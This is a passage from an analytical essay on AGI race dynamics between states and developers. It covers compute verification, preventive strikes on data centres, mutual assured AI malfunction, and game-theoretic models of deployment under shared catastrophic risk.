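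The length of the initial lead mattered less than one might expect. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the lead from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but the follower caught up in about a fifth of runs either way. Even a three-month lead may be very valuable if leads in AI reinforce themselves, but without that effect even a two-year lead will fade.

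The follower's chance to respond also depends on what makes the leader dominant. Once the leader had five times the follower's income, a strong programme to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-improving technology. The programme worked much better when dominance came from reinvested income. A state that believes in self-improving AI would therefore conclude that it has to act early.

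The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. Without the first assumption, shortages of skilled people and slow institutions would limit the leader's growth. There is also little historical support for permanent leads. An essay on the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others imitated them. The best sign that AI is different would be a leader whose advantage in methods keeps growing because its own models are doing the research.

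### Revenue and investors

In Gan's model, developers are paid only at the end of the race. Real developers have to pay for chips every month and are planning data centres that cost far more than the companies earn, so they need fast-growing revenue or investors who expect it. Abraham and colleagues cite a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

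A repeated version of their model shows how much current income can matter. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI. A country that accelerates alone then earns F, while one that shares a baseline pace earns C. For countries that commit to one pace until AGI arrives, the shared baseline is stable if

F − C < ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (c − (0.5 − x) × (A − B))

With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 2, the last bracket is 0.8. If p is 0.9, the right side is 0.09. An extra 0.09 per round, which is small compared with the final prize of 10, is then enough to make acceleration worthwhile. The further away AGI seems, the more current income matters. The model is about countries, but the same arithmetic applies to companies that need to keep their customers.

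Falling prices add to the pressure to race. If the price of a given capability falls fivefold a year and a developer makes no progress for six months, its rivals will be selling the same capability for 45% of the original price. At a 13-fold decline, they would charge 28%. At the slowest rate found for list prices, 1.7-fold, they would charge 77%, and the developer could wait much longer.

A pause in training also has a commercial benefit, because it frees chips to serve customers. When computing capacity is short, the first weeks of a pause might even increase revenue. Investors therefore have reason to accept short pauses but resist ones that last until customers start to leave.

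If all developers slowed down together, each could sell more of its compute and none would lose customers to a newer model. In the repeated game, countries can sustain such cooperation by threatening to accelerate permanently if any other country does. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next few rounds and countries do better when all are cautious than when all race. It also requires each country to notice when another breaks the deal.

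### The case that the race is overstated

Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, but it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, after which one side has won. It expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their use at home and their sale abroad. A country whose models are a few months behind can still do well in that contest if it puts them to work faster. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be more focused on spreading the use of AI, while the United States concentrates on the frontier. If so, the two governments are partly competing for different things.

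Followers may even have the advantage, since they can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes. But this is more likely in ordinary commercial uses than in cyber attack or automated research, where a lead of a few months might decide the outcome.

Even a mistaken belief in a decisive first-mover advantage can produce a race. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would bring such an advantage recommended a more aggressive US response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the same belief as a serious danger to the United States. It proposes reducing that danger through resilience, meaning the ability to absorb the shock of a rival's lead. In the RAND formula, resilience raises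 B, and a government can build resilience without its rival's consent.

### Counting compute to verify a slowdown

States or companies that agreed to slow down would want proof that the others were slowing down too. As Gan points out, a developer that secretly speeds up while everyone else complies improves its odds of winning the race. Compute is the obvious thing to check, but whether counting chips is enough depends on what the agreement limits.

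A limit on the share of compute used for research would be very hard to verify by counting chips, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing. Under Gan's common rule of 0.06%, Anthropic could use only about 700 of the H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for capability research. Switching another 2,100 to research, about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, would quadruple its research compute and double its pace. Those chips would already be in its data centres, so the count would be the same whether or not the company was cheating.

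A limit on very large training runs is more practical, because such runs are difficult to conceal. A run of 10^27 FLOP in nine months would need 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 140 megawatts at 1.1 kilowatts each. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need 13,000 and draw only about 14 megawatts, so the facility could pass for an ordinary data centre.

Outside estimates are far too uncertain for either purpose. The 90% range for China's compute in spring 2026 spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 200 clusters of 13,000. An agreement would need declared inventories, inspections and probably records from the chips. A limit set in FLOP would also have to fall as methods improved.

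Some experts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, think traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Compliance would be even harder to verify by counting chips, because the same chips can serve both uses.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. If the others discover a violation after three months and respond at once, the violator keeps at most a three-month head start. In Gan's contest, that raises its chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 38%. If they took a year to discover the violation, its chance would be 55%. Inspections that find a large hidden cluster within a few months could support a limit on the biggest runs, even if smaller projects went undetected.

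## Judging the incentive to strike first

A state that fears a rival's lead can try to overtake the rival, or it can attack the chips, power lines and people that the lead depends on. Such an attack is preemptive if it responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, and preventive if it aims to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later.

Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the standard example of preemption, though historians dispute how imminent the danger was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon. An attack on a data centre where a rival is training a model would nearly always be preventive too, because the model is not yet a weapon and may never become one.

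### When states attack to stop a shift in power

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have gone to war because they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. The usual explanation is that a rising state can't make a believable promise to leave its neighbour alone, because it will have less reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Robert Powell showing that such a shift in power can lead to war even when each side has complete information about the other.

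To give a state reason to strike first, an expected shift in power has to be large, because states usually accept a small loss of influence rather than fight. It also has to be fast, since a slow shift leaves time to rearm or negotiate, and lasting, because a state that expects to catch up can wait.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies this reasoning to AGI. Passages quoted in the newsletter Import AI list four variables: the kind of shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by carrying it out, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops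 AGI first.

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, gives the same findings. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and could use it in the attack, while a state without it has to act on a forecast. If they are right, the leader deserves at least as much attention as the follower, which most writing on the subject assumes would be the one to strike.

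The United States could also be the attacker if it fell behind. One American analyst has argued that Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first.

Import AI finds a dilemma in the RAND study. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but convincing them that it will be decisive could make an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty may add to the pressure to act, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

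### Compute as a target

Compute is the easiest part of an AI programme to attack. A large site takes about two years to build, satellites can photograph it, and it depends on power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker can damage. Software is much harder to find or destroy, and satellite images don't show when a model improves. For example, Mythos Preview's completion rate on the 32-step attack rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between AISI's two tests.

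How much delay would an attack buy? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts a campaign against American AI as effective if it delays development by at least six months. The formula used for export controls gives the share of compute an attacker would have to destroy:

share destroyed = 1 − (yearly compute growth)^(−delay in years)

If computing power grows 2.5× a year, an attacker would have to destroy 37% of a rival's stock to set it back by half a year. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the attacker would have to destroy more than 5 million, equivalent to almost eight sites like the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Much of the stock is in smaller sites, so the attacker would have to hit more targets than that.

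Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the opposing view, that compute is still very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Both can be true, because wrecking one company's largest site is much easier than holding back a whole country's AI development.

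Even losing 37% of compute might not delay the leading project. The five largest American developers used at most about half of the world's running AI compute in December 2025. After an attack, the US government could move chips from advertising, recommendation systems and ordinary cloud customers to frontier development.

An attack is even less useful against a capability that developers already know how to build. If an attacker destroyed 90% of American compute, about 1.4 million H100-equivalents would remain. That is 11 times what a developer would need for a nine-month training run of 10^27 FLOP, the high estimate for Mythos Preview. If the model already existed, copies of its weights would probably survive elsewhere.

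Falling costs also shorten the delay an attack causes. Suppose an attack cuts a developer to a tenth of its compute. If its effective compute then grows 15× a year, it returns to its old level in ln(10) ÷ ln(15) years, or about ten months. At 4.5× a year, recovery takes about 18 months.

By the same arithmetic, China would appear to gain too little from an attack to justify a war. China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so it would have to destroy four-fifths of American compute to draw level. At 15× annual growth, that fivefold advantage is equivalent to a lead of about seven months, which is also the average lag Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models since 2023. China could therefore reach today's American level by waiting about seven months. Only a government that expected the lead to become permanent in the meantime would have reason to go to war instead.

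Chip factories are a different kind of target from data centres. Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, so a war there would cut off most of the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. They do not claim that AI would have to be the cause, since Taiwan's status is already in dispute.

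### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was therefore willing to treat commercial data centres as military targets, even outside the United States.

The strikes are poor evidence about preventive attack because the conflict had already begun and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Bombing sites in the Gulf would also do little to hold back American AI, because only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China.

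The incentive to strike first matters for decisions about where to build AI data centers. Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, would cost about $38 billion at typical prices. An attacker could damage it with less risk of nuclear retaliation than if it stood in Texas. A government that hosts foreign chips may therefore also need to defend them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. This could range from covert interference with training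 runs to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to act this way by default, and they also argue that governments should try to stabilize the resulting balance.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives a personal probability for each, treating the United States as the leader and China as the attacker.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
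| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Modest changes to them shift the result a lot, since 80% for each premise would give 51% and 50% for each would give 13%. The premises also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

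MAIM requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. Mazarr doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects, given its espionage capabilities and the companies' weak security. But he notes that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder. A spy could report that a model had passed a test without knowing whether the model would change the balance of power.

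It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, AI development happens in many small steps, so a leader could keep adding chips and enlarging training runs without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act. The most commonly suggested red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, but it too could happen gradually.

In defense of MAIM, Delaney compares the problem to NATO airspace, where Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a member state shoot down one of its aircraft but is still more cautious than it would be if no member ever fired. An attacker could also show what it won't tolerate by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for talks. This works only if the victim reads the early attacks as a warning, and it may mistake a covert attack for an accident or a crime.

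MAIM's most serious weakness is the risk of escalation. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking and hired saboteurs, through assassinating researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. Milder attacks are easier to carry out but may not delay anything, while attacks severe enough to cause a long delay could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

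Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War balance. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. A side that thinks it can reach superintelligence before it is attacked also has a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks later answered critics in a paper with Adam Khoja, which Patell and Guest quote as claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is right, promises of good behaviour can't replace the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build such trust deliberately. The reply also does not refute Mazarr's point about first strikes, since distrust explains why a state might want to attack but does not make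 the resulting balance stable.

Someone who favours MAIM would build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and would accept weaker cybersecurity so that rivals could see and disrupt the work. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would do the reverse. Weak security would also let rivals steal model weights, so a government that adopted MAIM would give up part of what its export controls are meant to protect.

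### The "suicide region"

A larger expected disaster makes both sides more careful in a nuclear standoff, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it has no such effect in a race to AGI. In the model, two players each decide whether to deploy an AGI first. Deploying costs I and is safe with probability π. A safe deployment is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser, and if the deployment fails, both players lose D.

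For the nuclear case, Tan lets π stand for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. A state that waits is assumed to be safe, so it strikes only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the threshold is (1 + 20) ÷ 0.8, or about 26. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 251.

In the AGI race, a player who waits suffers the disaster anyway if the rival's system fails. The expected loss of (1 − π)D is part of the payoff for both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out. Deploying therefore beats waiting whenever the prize exceeds I ÷ π, or 1.25, whatever the value of D. If the prize is 10 and D is 100, deploying is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, while letting the rival deploy is worth −20. Each player prefers to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide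 region". It runs from 1.25 to 26 in this example, and it widens as D grows.

The cancellation depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the rival will certainly deploy if the first player waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that both players get 0 if nobody deploys. The threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

| Cost of disaster, D | Nuclear standoff | AGI race, rival certain to deploy | Rival 90% likely | Rival 50% likely |
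|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 26 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 1.3 | 26 | 126 |

Even with a rival that is 90% likely to deploy, raising the harm from disaster from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold sevenfold. Expected disaster therefore deters deployment in an AGI race unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy. Tan anticipates this objection and argues that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true of acceleration, but deploying a system that both sides think has a 20% chance of ruining them is a separate decision.

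Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. In a model that includes a probability of deployment, r, they could slow it. An accident that frightened both governments would lower each one's estimate of r, which would reduce the pressure to deploy.

More worryingly, Tan also finds that a larger disaster makes a player more eager to deploy if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If the player puts the chance of safety at 80% for its own system and 70% for the rival's, the threshold is (1 − 10) ÷ 0.8, which is below zero, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless, because it believes it is preventing a worse outcome. Several leading developers have justified their work in similar terms.

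### From deployment to attack

Tan's AGI model is about deploying a system, not bombing one, but the nuclear formula can be adapted to an attack on data centres. Let π now be the chance that the attack does not lead to nuclear war. A state that holds back is no longer safe, because it expects to lose some amount from the rival's lead. If the attack brings no other gain, it pays when

expected loss from waiting > I + (1 − π)D

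With the same numbers, the right side is 21. A government that rated subjugation at 100, as bad as nuclear war, would attack if it thought the chance of subjugation was above 21%. If the attack had only a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, as might be true of a cyberattack, the threshold would fall to 6%.

These figures assume that a successful attack removes all of the danger. If the rival rebuilds and a successful attack removes only a quarter of the danger, the threshold in the first case rises from 21% to about 53%. Cheap attacks with little risk of escalation are therefore the most likely, even though they achieve less. Missile strikes make sense only to a government that is fairly sure it is about to lose everything and confident that the strikes will have a lasting effect.

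### Would leaders believe it, and would they attack?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would reach that level of certainty. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and politicians without direct experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. The researchers also find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

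According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China describe experts who see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with years between a discovery and its practical effect. Mythos Preview's advantage was concentrated in cyber, which fits the unevenness he expects, but it arrived in a sudden jump rather than in small steps.

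Nuclear weapons also limit what a rival could do with superintelligence. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI would not enable a country to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker couldn't test such an operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command systems off any network. A country that can still retaliate is hard to subjugate, so it has less reason to start a preventive war.

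But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

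RAND's exercises give some evidence of how beliefs affect decisions. In the scenario Predd and colleagues describe, American participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, but those more worried about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise was run only six times and participants faced no real consequences, so it is better evidence of how officials reason than of what they would do.

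### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial uses hardened or hidden sites and spare capacity to make an attack less likely to work. Punishment threatens retaliation, which is credible as a response to a missile strike but much less so as a response to sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, for instance through openness or shared technology.

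Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on denial. A state following it would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state confident that it can survive a period of inferiority expects to lose less by waiting, so it has less reason to strike.

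Resilience also has drawbacks. Spreading chips over many sites to limit the damage from an attack makes training less efficient. Hidden or underground sites would be harder to inspect, so any agreement to limit large training runs would be harder to verify. A rival might also see a hardened data centre as a sign that its owner was preparing to race.

Mazarr therefore combines resilience with reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and watch each other's progress closely. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

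Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it led in AI, could make a promise of restraint believable. A public pledge helps if breaking it would do an aggressive government more harm than it could gain from overwhelming power. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A later government could also have different aims.

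A stronger option is to make aggression difficult or impossible in advance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their more practical proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and changing who must approve the use of force. Mechanisms that would make aggression impossible mostly depend on technology that does not exist yet.

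But restraint doesn't have to convince a rival completely. A rival will fear subjugation only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it. If the rival puts each of these at 70%, the combined probability is 34%, above the 21% threshold in the earlier example. If restraint lowers only the last to 40%, the combined probability falls to 20%, just below the threshold. Reassurance may therefore work best on a government that is already unsure, and accomplish little with one that is convinced of both American superiority and hostility.

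Sharing the benefits would address the motive more directly. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives a large enough share of the prize, about 49% when D is 100. The winner would then have to give up almost all of its advantage, which no leading government is likely to accept.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, concluding that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put their survival first, then the reason for racing to build it is also a reason for others to attack whoever gets close. An American government that believes in a decisive advantage should expect China to believe in it too, so it has to weigh the benefit of winning against the risk that China will act first.
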